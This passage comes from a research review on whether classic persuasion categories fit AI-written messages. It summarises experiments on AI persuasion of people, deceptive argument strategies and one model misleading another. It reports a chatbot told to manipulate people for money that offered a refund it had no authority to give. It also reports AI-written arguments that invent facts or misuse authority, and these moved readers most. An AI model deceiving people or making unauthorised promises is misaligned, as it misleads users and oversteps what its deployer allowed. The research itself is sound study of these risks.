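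If guilt induction is a typical case, it is also hard to group techniques consistently by how much freedom they leave the receiver. Guilt induction lies near the border between acceptable and unacceptable influence, and the three models agreed on very few of the conversations that contained it. Threats should be easier to label consistently because the sender usually has to state the penalty, but Qwen found only five in 10,600 turns, too few to test this.

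Annotators can also agree on how to apply a label that doesn't mean what its name suggests. Wang and colleagues' annotators reached an alpha above 0.70 on every label, including foot-in-the-door, even though some of the sentences labeled foot-in-the-door don't use that technique.

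## Whether the labels predict changed minds

Even if every annotator agreed that the charity's text message used social proof, a gift and a deadline, a fundraiser would still want to know whether messages with those labels raise more money than messages without them. Researchers can investigate this by labelling past conversations and comparing their outcomes, or by running an experiment in which they randomly assign each persuader a strategy and measure what the receivers do or think afterwards.

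### Donations in the charity conversations

*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* compared its labels with the outcomes of all 1,017 Save the Children conversations, 545 of which (53.6 percent) led to a donation.

The 11 categories barely predicted whether people donated. None was significantly related to donating after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. A statistical model that used the categories together had a pseudo R² of about 0.015, on a scale where 0 means predicting no better than giving every conversation the same odds and values near 1 mean almost perfect prediction. Given one conversation that led to a donation and one that didn't, the model would rate the first as more likely to lead to one 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

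One reason is that the conversations used many of the same categories. The average conversation contained between four and five strategies, and 72 percent included an appeal to norms, morality or values. Knowing that a persuader made such an appeal therefore does little to distinguish her from the others. Mistakes in the labels would also weaken any real association.

Some individual strategies did better. The researchers tested the 22 that appeared in at least 20 conversations, and three stood out:

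| Strategy | Donation rate with it | Donation rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt induction | 32.7% | 56.0% |
| Reciprocity | 72.2% | 52.2% |
| Commitment and consistency | 63.5% | 51.2% |

The result for guilt is the most reliable. The gap was about 23 percentage points whichever of the three models supplied the labels, even though the models mostly flagged different conversations. The average gift was also much smaller, at $0.67 compared with $2.34. The gap for reciprocity was 20 points with Qwen's labels, 10 with Phi-4's and 6 with Mistral's, and the 6-point gap was not statistically significant.

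Guilt may put people off because they feel pushed, or persuaders may turn to guilt because people have already refused. A persuader whose conversation is going well has little reason to try guilt, while one who has just heard "no" may be running out of ideas. When guilt first appeared early in a conversation, 45.9 percent of people donated, compared with 34.3 percent when it first appeared in the middle and 15.6 percent when it first appeared late. Only the late group differed significantly from conversations without guilt. These figures are consistent with persuaders saving guilt for people who had already refused, but a late appeal could also do more harm because it leaves no time to repair the damage.

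Reciprocity has the opposite problem. In the paper's example, the persuader says "That's great! Every bit helps" before offering to match the donation, which sounds like a reply to someone who has just agreed to give. If many matching offers come at that point, the label marks conversations in which the person has already agreed to donate. Even if the offers did cause some donations, that would be poor evidence for Cialdini's principle, because a matching offer is not a favour already received.

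The researchers tried to allow for this by adjusting for how positive and interested the other person sounded. Guilt was still associated with about 40 percent lower odds of donating, and reciprocity with higher odds. However, they measured tone and interest over the whole conversation, including people's replies to the guilt and any promise to donate. The adjustment could therefore remove part of a real effect and fail to remove all of the reverse effect. Settling the question would require randomly assigning which persuaders use guilt.

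An earlier analysis of the same conversations had a different result. According to the newer paper, Wang and colleagues tested their ten labels on 252 conversations in 2019 and found that only "donation information" predicted donations. They did not correct for the number of tests. If none of the labels had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still appear significant about 40 percent of the time.

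The two analyses don't contradict each other, because neither had the labels needed to test the other's finding. The ten earlier labels included neither guilt nor reciprocity, and the 41 later strategies have no equivalent of donation information. In both analyses, though, most labels were of little use in predicting who would donate.

### Choosing the strategy at random

Language models make the experiment easier to run because researchers can assign a different strategy to each conversation, and the model can't switch to guilt when a refusal seems likely unless its instructions allow it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran such an experiment with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued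 for it, and rated it again. The researchers measured the effect as the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of people who had no such conversation.

One group of models received no strategy, only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The others received one of these:

- Present facts and evidence.
- Tell stories and share personal experiences.
- Connect the position to the listener's moral values.
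- Draw out the listener's views before arguing, a method called deep canvassing.
- Show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones.
- Use rhetorical methods from debates in the British parliament.
- Choose freely from all of the above.

Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion most, by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for models given no strategy. The next-best instruction added only 1.4 points over no strategy. Instructions to use deep canvassing or to connect the position to moral values both did significantly worse than no strategy. The instruction closest to social proof was to show that other people agree, and it added at most 1.4 points because it ranked no higher than second.

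The choice of strategy therefore made a modest difference. The best strategy added 2.3 points to the 8.3 that a model achieved without one. These figures also describe the instructions given to the models, which may not match what the models wrote. A model told to show that others agree may quote a survey result, which is also a fact, so an annotator labelling the conversations might sort them quite differently.

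Hackenburg and colleagues then counted how many checkable factual claims the models made. Strategies that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.76. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The correlation is very uncertain because it is based on only eight sets of instructions, and its plausible range is 0.05 to 0.99. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers varied the model and its training. Across all the versions they tested, the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

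This gives some support to Kellermann and Cole's proposal to record features instead of strategies. Counting claims doesn't require deciding whether a sentence is a moral appeal or an appeal to values. But the claims themselves may not change people's minds, because a model that makes more claims probably also writes more and sounds better informed.

The claims don't seem to need to be true to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became neither more persuasive nor significantly less so. Telling a model to focus on information could even make it less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

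### AI against expert persuaders

If the number of claims determines how persuasive a message is, a model should have a large advantage over people, because people type slowly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three of their four studies, people discussed one of ten British policy questions with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The researchers instructed all the AI systems to present information.

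The human persuaders had every reason to try hard, with prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The AI still changed opinions more than any group of them did:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
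| 56 elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the issues | 4.6 |

Next, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54 percent more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been due to chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

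Making the AI's messages shorter and slower worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words per message and answered almost at once, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to about 51 words and made it wait 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. People also found its arguments weaker and felt they had learned less, and these two ratings fell more than their ratings of how well it understood them or how enjoyable it was.

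Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in average effect. This figure can't be compared directly with the 1.5 percent that strategy labels accounted for in the charity conversations, because averaging over hundreds of conversations removes most of the differences between individual people that make a single conversation so hard to predict. Still, the human persuaders' own descriptions of their strategies predicted less than the number of claims did. In 71 percent of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive, on average, than the fact-based ones.

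The number of claims doesn't explain one comparison so well. The coached debaters added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase, so they must have made between four and five in total. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Either the debaters chose their facts more carefully, or something besides the number of claims affects how persuasive a conversation is.

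Most of the opinion change also wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. A label that predicts an immediate change of 10 points may therefore predict very little about what someone will think a year later.

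### Who people think they are arguing with

The same words can have different effects depending on who seems to be writing them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of taste, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial position. Some people believed they were chatting with an AI, and others believed they were chatting with another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

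Tomaino attributes this to people's belief that an AI can't change its mind. In pilot studies, people said that an AI's opinions were fixed in advance or that it had no real opinions. There is little point in arguing with something that can't be convinced, and people who don't come up with counterarguments have fewer reasons to keep their own view.

Another possible explanation comes from a study by Tormala and Lu, reported by Stanford University (2025). People were more open to messages against their own position when they were told that an AI had written them. They thought an AI was better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on persuading them. Both explanations could be true, and either would make it hard to predict an effect from the text alone. An annotator would give the two versions of Tomaino's conversations the same labels, because the same model was following the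 same instructions.

This finding also complicates the test with the slowed-down AI. A partner who types nearly 300 words in under a second is obviously not a person. When the researchers limited the AI's speed and length, people rated it as 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale. The AI may therefore have lost some of its advantage because people started to argue back, as they would with a human opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, fast messages give people less chance to think of objections. To separate these causes, researchers could tell everyone that they were talking to an AI and vary only the number of claims.

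### Using labels to predict which argument wins

Labels can also be useful for prediction without explaining anything. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* used discussions from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post opinions, invite challenges, and mark replies that change their minds. The researchers gave language models pairs of replies from the same discussion and tested whether the models could identify the one that had changed the poster's mind.

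The researchers had each of five models analyse a reply for each of the six SemEval-2023 groups of techniques and then score it from 1 to 10. Picking the reply with the higher average score was right 60.6 to 62.8 percent of the time, depending on the model. Training a small neural network to combine the scores raised accuracy to between 61.3 and 64.5 percent. The best simpler method for each model, which used a single score and didn't mention strategies, was right 59.5 to 62.0 percent of the time.

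The paper concludes that thinking about strategies improves prediction, but the improvement is small and probably comes partly from training. The neural network was trained on 2,746 pairs with known winners, while the simpler methods were not. Without that training, the strategy scores did between 1.2 points worse and 2.1 points better than the best simpler method for the same model. In a test of 807 pairs, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The scores also reflect more than whether a strategy is present, because the models were rating how persuasive the reply was.

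The same paper used strategy scores to predict how much people gave in the Save the Children conversations. The typical error was 4.63, compared with more than 100 for models that predicted the amount directly. The average donation was only $2.17, so the direct predictions must have been very unrealistic. Training on several hundred actual donations would be enough to avoid such predictions, since people rarely give $100. A fairer test would compare the strategy scores with a method that always predicts the average.

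Another approach is to predict which people will respond to a technique. Braca and Dondio (2023), in *Persuasive communication systems*, showed 1,022 people statements about the benefits of higher education, each written with a different technique, and asked how influenced they felt. Their models used people's personality, beliefs and background to predict the answers, with 53 to 70 percent accuracy. The models were most accurate for flattery and rhetorical devices such as repetition, and less accurate for authority and social proof. This is weak evidence about changed minds, because people may not know what influenced them and may be reluctant to admit that flattery did.

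Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, found much larger differences between techniques, but both the persuader and the target were language models. One copy of a model tried to convince another of something false, for example that the writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris rather than Munich. The persuader used either no strategy or one of 11, including scarcity, authority and conformity. An attempt counted as a success if the target then gave the false answer.

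The results depended heavily on the model. Scarcity raised the success rate of Meta's Llama from 29 to 42 percent, but raised Alibaba's Qwen only from 44 to 46 percent. Repetition raised Qwen's success rate and slightly lowered Llama's. Flattery lowered the success rate of all four models. No strategy worked best for every model, and for most models no strategy worked best for every kind of fact.

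Ju and colleagues therefore trained three of the models to choose a strategy to suit each case, by rewarding strategies that had worked over ones that had failed. They report that the trained models persuaded better under most instructions, which is true for Llama and Falcon. The most direct test of whether a model can choose well, though, is to let it pick the strategy itself. In that test, Llama improved by 1.3 points and Falcon by 1.6, while Qwen got 3.6 points worse. The models' choices also changed little. Llama relied on the quality of its arguments in 71 percent of cases before training and 67 percent afterwards.

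Such an experiment can show how easily one AI system can mislead another, but even a clear success would be little evidence of how people respond. A model that gives the wrong city after reading a message about scarcity hasn't felt that it might miss out, so a company couldn't use the result to predict which messages would work on its customers.

### Opinions and requests

Defenders of Cialdini's principles can object that most of these experiments measure the wrong outcome. The classic studies measured whether people agreed to buy raffle tickets, put up a billboard or take young offenders to the zoo, while the AI studies mostly measure opinions about policy. Someone who learns that two thousand neighbours have given to a charity may well send £5, but learning that her neighbours disagree with her about taxation gives her no particular reason to change her view. Social proof could still work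 well on a donation page even if it does poorly in a policy debate.

The best evidence for this objection comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments with 14,779 people in the United Kingdom, the researchers used AI models to try to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The researchers also asked participants whether they supported the petition, to compare the effect on opinions with the effect on actions.

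Changing people's opinions and getting them to sign hardly seemed related. The correlation between them was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few points, these figures are very imprecise (the first is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5), so they don't prove that opinions and actions are unrelated.

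The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Giving people information about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing opinions, as in the 2025 study, but the least effective for getting signatures:

| Strategy | Increase in signing, in points |
|---|---|
| Free choice among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Asking for a series of growing commitments | 20.6 |
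| Information about the issue | 16.2 |

The other four strategies fell between the last two rows: arousing emotion, describing the person as someone who acts on her values, asking her to imagine regretting inaction, and explaining what a single signature can achieve. How much people felt they had learned was closely related to changes in their opinions (0.85) but not to signing (−0.16).

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that information persuades people who disagree, while getting people to act often means prompting those who already agree. Their data support this, since opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who had. A supporter who signs because someone asked her to has complied without changing her mind.

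These results support Cialdini's principle of consistency in particular. Asking for growing commitments, which is closely related to foot-in-the-door, worked better than presenting facts at getting signatures. An evaluator who measured only opinions would have missed this difference.

But the experiment also suggests that the choice of strategy may matter little for actions. Every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points, and the best beat the worst by only 7.5 points. The comparison group had chatted about a neutral subject, such as recycling, so nobody had spent several minutes encouraging them to sign. Much of the increase could come from that encouragement, which all eight strategies shared. A company that wanted more signatures might gain more by getting more people to start the conversation than by refining its strategy.

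*LLMs as Scalable Tools for Interactive Consumer Behavior Experiments* had an AI talk with people about eating meat, or shopping at Amazon and Walmart, and recorded their attitudes and actual choices. Factual appeals worked particularly well on both, which counts against a simple division in which facts change opinions and Cialdini's principles produce action. Appeals to what most people think were less effective, apparently because people who felt manipulated became sceptical.

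In their fourth study, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that an AI using facts could raise real money. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI, which was instructed to explain what an individual donation achieves, increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, while the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence. Afterwards, people rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about, including emotion, commitment and regret, although its instructions mentioned only one. Those ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, so we can't tell from them which technique worked.

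Facts about what a donation achieves may have worked here because they differ from facts about an issue. The study did not compare them with any other strategy, so it can't show that they work better than a principle such as reciprocity. None of the petition strategies used reciprocity, scarcity or social proof by itself either. A poor showing in policy debates doesn't refute those three principles, but these experiments haven't yet shown that they work.

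Cialdini presents social proof as a way of deciding what is right, which people have to do about taxes and railways as well as hotel towels. If, as the objection implies, the principle works only when someone makes a request, it is narrower than a universal human tendency, and a researcher who finds it in a chatbot's political messages has little reason to expect readers to change their minds.

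## Whether AI-written messages fit the old categories

Cialdini developed his principles by watching people persuade people, and most of them assume something about the person asking. Joe had paid for the cola he gave away. The woman who collected for charity on a campus could plausibly have been a student like the people she approached. A language model can also write "I'm a student here, too", and an annotator would label the sentence as unity even though the model isn't a student.

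### What each principle assumes about the sender

The table compares these assumptions with a chatbot's position. The deployer is the company, charity or person that puts the chatbot into use.

| Principle | What it assumes | What a chatbot can do by itself | What only the deployer can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The sender has given something, usually at some cost | Give useful help | Gifts, discounts and concessions |
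| Scarcity | Something really is running out | Report shortages it knows about | Stock figures and deadlines |
| Social proof | Other people really did it | Cite published figures | Records of what customers or donors did |
| Authority | The sender has expertise or a position | Know the subject | An official role |
| Liking | The sender is pleasant, cooperative or similar | Be pleasant and cooperative | Very little |
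| Unity | The sender belongs to the receiver's group | Claim to belong | The name of a group the receiver belongs to |
| Consistency | The receiver has already said or done something | Refer back to earlier messages | Records of earlier dealings |

If a chatbot had written the charity's text message, the charity would have had to supply the facts about the two thousand neighbours, the free cards and the matching donor. With those facts in its instructions, the chatbot could send an honest message that fits three old categories. It could also send exactly the same words without having been given the facts, but it would then be making the claims up.

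Consistency fits AI-written messages most easily, because it depends on what the receiver has done. A chatbot can quote what a customer said twenty minutes ago, which few salesmen could do accurately.

Psychologists distinguish authority based on expertise from authority based on rank, and the two apply differently to AI. A model may give better information about a drug than anyone else the user can easily ask, and following its advice may then be as sensible as following a pharmacist's. But it has no pharmacy qualification and no licence that could be revoked, so any claim to have these credentials would be false. A model's rank comes from the organisation that deploys it, so a tax office's chatbot speaks for the tax office even if its answers about tax are poor.

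It is less clear whether reciprocity applies to chatbots. A chatbot can give someone an hour of useful help with a job application, but it gives up nothing to do so. The lack of sacrifice may not matter much, since Disabled American Veterans raised its response rate with address labels worth a few cents. But the charity had to buy and post the labels, and none of the experiments described so far tested whether people feel they owe a chatbot anything for a good answer.

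Persuasion has changed medium before, when shops, charities and borrowers moved from conversation to websites. The same principles still applied, but people had different evidence for judging the messages. A diner can see that a restaurant is full, while a traveller who reads that one room is left at a certain price has to trust the website. The categories changed as well. Borrowers on Kiva and Reddit could hardly give a stranger a gift before asking for money, so Chen and Yang applied "reciprocity" to promises of repayment. Designers of health and fitness apps added techniques such as self-monitoring, which have no close equivalent in a salesperson's pitch.

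If researchers follow this precedent for AI, they will keep the old names, stretch some of their meanings and add techniques that depend on the technology. The comparison is limited, however, because the borrower who promised on Reddit to repay a loan could keep or break that promise, while a chatbot can keep a promise only if its deployer has agreed to honor it.

### Persuasion in everyday conversations

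In most research on AI persuasion, researchers tell a model to persuade. Poungpeth and colleagues instead studied "spontaneous persuasion", their term for the techniques models use when nobody has asked them to persuade. They took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums, on mental health, marketing, politics and simple explanations of complicated subjects, and rewrote each post as a one-sentence question. One question was why so many people now have trouble with gluten when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years.

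A model then played a user who continued the conversation in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or telling an anecdote. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 each answered under two sets of instructions, one minimal and one asking for persuasion. This produced 6,000 conversations (40 questions × 15 styles × 5 models × 2 sets of instructions). For comparison, the researchers collected 372 of the most upvoted human replies to the original posts. They had Gemini label everything with the 2024 list.

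With minimal instructions, the models used at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 turns:

| | AI turns | Reddit replies |
|---|---|---|
| At least one technique | 99.96% | 63.4% |
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% |
| Framing | 34.3% | about 5% |
| Encouragement | 19.6% | about 10% |

Negative emotion was 10.3 percentage points more common in people's replies than in the AI turns, and testimony from non-experts was 7.8 points more common. People also used time pressure and appeals to what others think one should do, which were rare or absent in the AI turns. Only people made threats. Compliments were about equally common in both.

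The techniques varied greatly with the subject of the conversation. Logical appeals appeared in 82 percent of AI turns in the simple explanations and in about 76 percent in the conversations on politics. In the mental health conversations, encouragement stood out most, appearing in 53.1 percent of turns. The simulated user's style mattered much less, although models gave more compliments to users who told anecdotes and more evidence to those who asked factual questions.

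The models also differed in how often they used each technique. Claude Sonnet 4 used more logic and evidence than average, GPT-5 used more framing, and Qwen3 used more positive emotion and affirmation. Gemini stood out for "reciprocity", at 7.5 points above average, but in the 2024 list that term means adapting to the other person.

### When an explanation counts as persuasion

The figure of 7,654 out of 7,657 turns depends heavily on what the label set counts as a technique. The labelling instructions included three worked examples. In one, a chatbot explains that nicotine patches deliver a controlled dose and so reduce cravings, and the correct label is "logical appeal". In another, the chatbot replies, "Yes, death due to smoking is tragically common", and the correct label is "confirmation bias", because the reply confirms what the user thought. None of the examples shows a turn without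 a technique.

By this standard, a clear answer to almost any question is persuasive. Someone who asks how nicotine patches work may well change her mind about them after reading an accurate explanation, but the reply need not have been an attempt to persuade her. Kowal and colleagues' definition of an attempt, which requires an apparent goal of shaping beliefs or actions, would exclude many such answers. The audit is good evidence that models explain themselves in nearly every turn, but not that they try to persuade people that often. The evidence for persuasion is weaker still because the experts who checked the labelling model had not marked about four in ten of the techniques it found.

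The comparison with people is fairer in that both sets of texts were labelled from the same list, but the people and the models were responding to different prompts. One of the political posts was a news headline about demands for Jared Kushner to resign, followed by an angry quotation. The researchers turned it into a neutral question about whether he had abandoned a national Covid-19 testing plan. The models answered that question, while the Reddit users had reacted to the headline, which could explain some of the negative emotion in the users' replies.

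Readers also upvote replies they enjoy or agree with, so a short joke may get more upvotes than a careful explanation. The comparison would be fairer if people answered the same one-sentence questions at similar length. The labelling model was also less accurate on the Reddit replies, so it may have missed some of their techniques.

A model played the user in every conversation and ended it once the simulated user had the information they wanted. The answering models weren't quite acting as chatbots, because their instructions were to "generate the next response AI would make" in a transcript. Poungpeth and colleagues compared two ways of generating the conversations and found that writing them one turn at a time gave more realistic answers. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to everyday chatbot use. Their finding that the user's style hardly matters seems the most doubtful,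 since a real user who is upset may respond in ways that a model told to vent does not.

When models had instructions to persuade, logical appeals became only slightly more common, rising to 77.4 percent of turns. Framing rose by 18.4 percentage points, while questions and prompts that encourage the user to reflect fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7 percent. Heavy framing and a lack of such questions may therefore distinguish deliberate persuasion from explanation better than logical appeals do. However, the instructions also described the model as an expert in simplifying complex information, which may have caused some of the change.

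Poungpeth and colleagues use the elaboration likelihood model to interpret the contrast between people and AI. They suggest that people tend to persuade by the peripheral route, through emotion and social pressure, while AI uses the central route of logic and evidence. Labels can't establish this, since a tired reader may trust a long answer for its eight bullet points without considering any of them.

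### How the task changes the techniques

The techniques a model uses also depend on what it is selling and what it knows. Fan and colleagues recruited 274 Americans to test a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. Afterwards, each participant chatted with an AI that had one of three jobs: raising money for Save the Children, getting money out of them by any means, or steering them towards a "featured" hotel in New York. A model labelled each sentence the AI wrote, using the categories of the 2024 list:

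| Category | Charity | Money by any means | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 10.2% | 2.4% | 6.7% |
| Credibility | 8.9% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| Relationship | 7.8% | 8.9% | 4.0% |
| Information bias, including framing | 2.7% | 9.4% | 23.2% |
| Scarcity | 0.04% | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| Deception | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| No technique | 52.1% | 47.9% | 31.3% |

Scarcity appeared in two of the 5,078 sentences about the charity and in 282 of the 1,878 about hotels. It accounts for more than a fifth of the hotel sentences that used a technique.

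The researchers partly caused this difference. They invented the hotels and gave the featured ones fewer free rooms to encourage appeals to scarcity. One featured Marriott, for example, had a single room left, while a similar Marriott that was not featured had ten. They also told the hotel model that it could mention availability. The charity model had no shortage to report and almost never invented one. The result therefore shows how much the deployer matters, but it doesn't show that AI travel agents naturally favour scarcity.

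The model that had to get money by any means is more worrying. Its instructions were to "manipulate" the person into paying, and included no product and no deadline except a limit of ten rounds of conversation. It still used scarcity in 230 sentences. One participant agreed to pay, with imaginary money like everyone in the experiment, because the model had offered a refund that its instructions didn't mention. A text classifier could label the offer, but only someone who had read the instructions would know that the model had no authority to make it.

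Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, found yet another mix of strategies in arguments about controversial claims. They had models argue for claims taken from debate websites and other collections, then labelled the messages with Chen and Yang's eight strategies. Both large and small models relied mostly on evidence, credibility and impact. Cheng and You conclude that models prefer strategies based on information, but the task gave the models little reason to use the others. Unlike Chen and Yang's borrowers, someone arguing about public policy has no loan to promise to repay and usually no shortage or deadline to mention.

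The labelling model also picked the top three strategies in each message. That is a reasonable way to find the most prominent ones, but it can't show whether a model used the other five occasionally or never.

### What models plan and what they write

Models can also plan to use a technique and then leave it out of the message. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* simulated small social networks in which AI agents posted messages to other agents. One or two agents in each network had to persuade the rest to support or oppose a policy, such as banning the sale of new petrol cars by 2035. Each persuader wrote a plan before acting. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to label the plans and the finished messages with Cialdini's original six principles.

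Only 72.7 percent of the principles in the plans also appeared in the messages that followed. The drop was much larger for some principles than for others:

| Principle | In the plan | In the message |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (Cialdini's consistency) | 90.2% | 74.7% |
| Social proof | 84.8% | 49.6% |
| Reciprocity | 14.0% | 16.5% |

Authority, liking and scarcity each fell by 4 to 9 points. The researchers looked for signs that the persuaders had expressed the missing principles in other ways, such as by liking or reposting other agents' messages, and found almost none.

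One possible reason social proof appears much less often in the messages than in the plans is that it requires facts about other people. An agent can plan to show that support is widespread, but the message has to say who supports the policy, and the agent may have no figures. If so, the agents planned to cite popular support more readily than they made up evidence of it. Another possible explanation is that a plan often names its strategy, which makes it easier to label than a finished message. Human judges checked the labels on the messages but not those on the plans, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

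Someone who wants to know which techniques readers will encounter should label the messages, but a model's plan is better evidence of what it was trying to do. Threats or false claims in a plan would give a developer good reason to worry even if they never appeared in the message.

The high figure for commitment needs similar care, because each persuader's first message went to agents that had not yet said or done anything in the simulation. If commitment really appears in three-quarters of the messages, the label probably also covers general calls to take a stand.

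The mix of techniques again depended on the subject. The GPT models appealed to authority in 81 percent of their messages about technology policy but in only 7 percent of those about cultural and social norms, where they relied on liking and commitment instead. GPT-4o also used commitment more and liking less when a second agent argued the other side. A single figure for how often a model appeals to authority is therefore hard to interpret without the topic and the setting.

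### Eight strategies drawn from AI-written arguments

All these studies begin with an existing list, so they can only find techniques that someone has already named. Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, started instead from AI-written messages. They used 840 arguments by Claude models from an earlier collection and generated 840 more with each of the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families. The models had permission to deceive, and the resulting 3,360 arguments covered subjects such as drug imports and self-driving cars.

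People and language models then described the main deceptive pattern in each argument. The researchers didn't let a model analyse text written by models from its own family, because it might treat patterns common in its own output as normal. After experts merged similar descriptions, 79 candidate strategies remained.

To stay on the list, a strategy had to pass two tests taken from older theory. It had to appeal to reason, emotion or the speaker's credibility, which is Aristotle's division of rhetoric. It also had to distort information by stating something false, hiding something relevant or being evasive. Experts merged the survivors into eight strategies. The names and descriptions below are those of Yeo and colleagues, and the last column gives the nearest equivalents in the lists discussed earlier:

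| Strategy | What the message does | Nearest older label |
|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Invents facts or selects convenient ones | "False information" and "misrepresentation" in the 2024 list |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Keeps the claim vague and challenges others to disprove it | No close match |
| Logical fallacies | Draws a conclusion that the reasons don't support | Several SemEval-2023 labels, such as "false dilemma" |
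| Topic manipulation | Changes the subject, distorts the other side's view or attacks its supporters | "Red herring", "straw man" and attacks on reputation |
| Emotional manipulation | Uses pity, fear or hope in place of reasons | "Appeal to fear or prejudice"; Marwell and Schmitt's altruism |
| Appeal to social norms | Treats majority opinion or tradition as proof | Social proof |
| Manipulative framing | Slants the issue through words and metaphors | "Loaded language" and framing |
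| Authority misuse | Invents credentials or quotes experts out of context | Authority |

Neither Cialdini's principles nor Marwell and Schmitt's techniques include a good equivalent for the first four, all of which imitate reasoning. The SemEval labels cover fallacies and changes of subject but not invented or selected facts. Only uncertainty exploitation has no close match in any of the four lists. Even that is not new, since logicians have long criticised people who argue that a claim must be true because nobody has disproved it.

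The taxonomy's more useful addition is to record both how each strategy appeals to the reader and how it deceives. Cialdini's authority label covers both real and fake experts. In one example of authority misuse, a message attributes praise for AI companions to the Nobel laureate Eric Kandel. Under an older list, the message would get the same label whether or not Kandel had said this.

However, some of the classifications are too rigid. Authority misuse counts as falsification, although its definition also covers real experts speaking outside their field. The example given for an appeal to social norms is the claim that most developed countries already register drones. If that is true, it deceives nobody and is a relevant reason to consider registration.

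### How readers responded to the eight strategies

Yeo and colleagues then tested the strategies on 602 people, divided into ten groups. Eight groups each read arguments that used a single strategy, one read arguments that combined three strategies, and a control group read arguments that relied only on facts. The arguments covered topics on which many people had no firm opinion, such as limits on space tourism. Each person read ten arguments of about 250 to 300 words, half supporting the person's own view and half opposing it, and rated a claim from 1 to 7 before and after each argument.

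Information manipulation worked best, moving readers in the intended direction 69.7 percent of the time when the message opposed their view and 35.2 percent of the time when it supported their view. Uncertainty exploitation succeeded 57.3 and 28.2 percent of the time, respectively. Authority misuse and topic manipulation each succeeded just under 40 percent of the time when the message opposed the reader's view.

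Part of the difference between opposing and supporting arguments comes from the scale, since someone who starts at 6 can move up by only one point but down by five. The comparison with the control group is more informative, because those readers also had more room to move when an argument opposed them. Information manipulation and uncertainty exploitation still had significantly larger effects on people who disagreed than the control messages did. Most of the older lists leave out these two strategies, so an evaluator who used only Cialdini's principles could miss the messages that changed opinions most.

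The advantage for invented facts seems to conflict with Hackenburg's 2025 experiment, in which telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. One difference is that people in that experiment could question the model, while these readers saw a single argument and could not reply. Each strategy also had only 20 arguments, one for and one against each of ten claims, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote them all. If it was better at inventing statistics than at writing emotional appeals, the results would partly reflect that difference in skill.

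Combining three strategies worked no better than the strongest one alone. The researchers suggest that one powerful strategy may leave little room for more change, or that using several together makes readers suspicious. They also think that emotional and credibility-based strategies may need a longer conversation to work, because people respond to a computer more as they would to a person once a relationship begins to develop.

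In interviews, ten people read arguments that used the two strongest strategies and said what they were thinking. Some were persuaded by arguments whose figures they didn't believe. One participant thought a statistic was "too absurdly high" but found the situation plausible without it. Another doubted the figures in an argument for banning petrol cars but still moved from strong opposition to a neutral position. Ten interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that warning readers about false numbers may not be enough if the story around the numbers still seems reasonable. In the main experiment, though, people who knew more about a topic changed their minds less when an argument opposed their view.

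### Extending the old lists or starting from AI text

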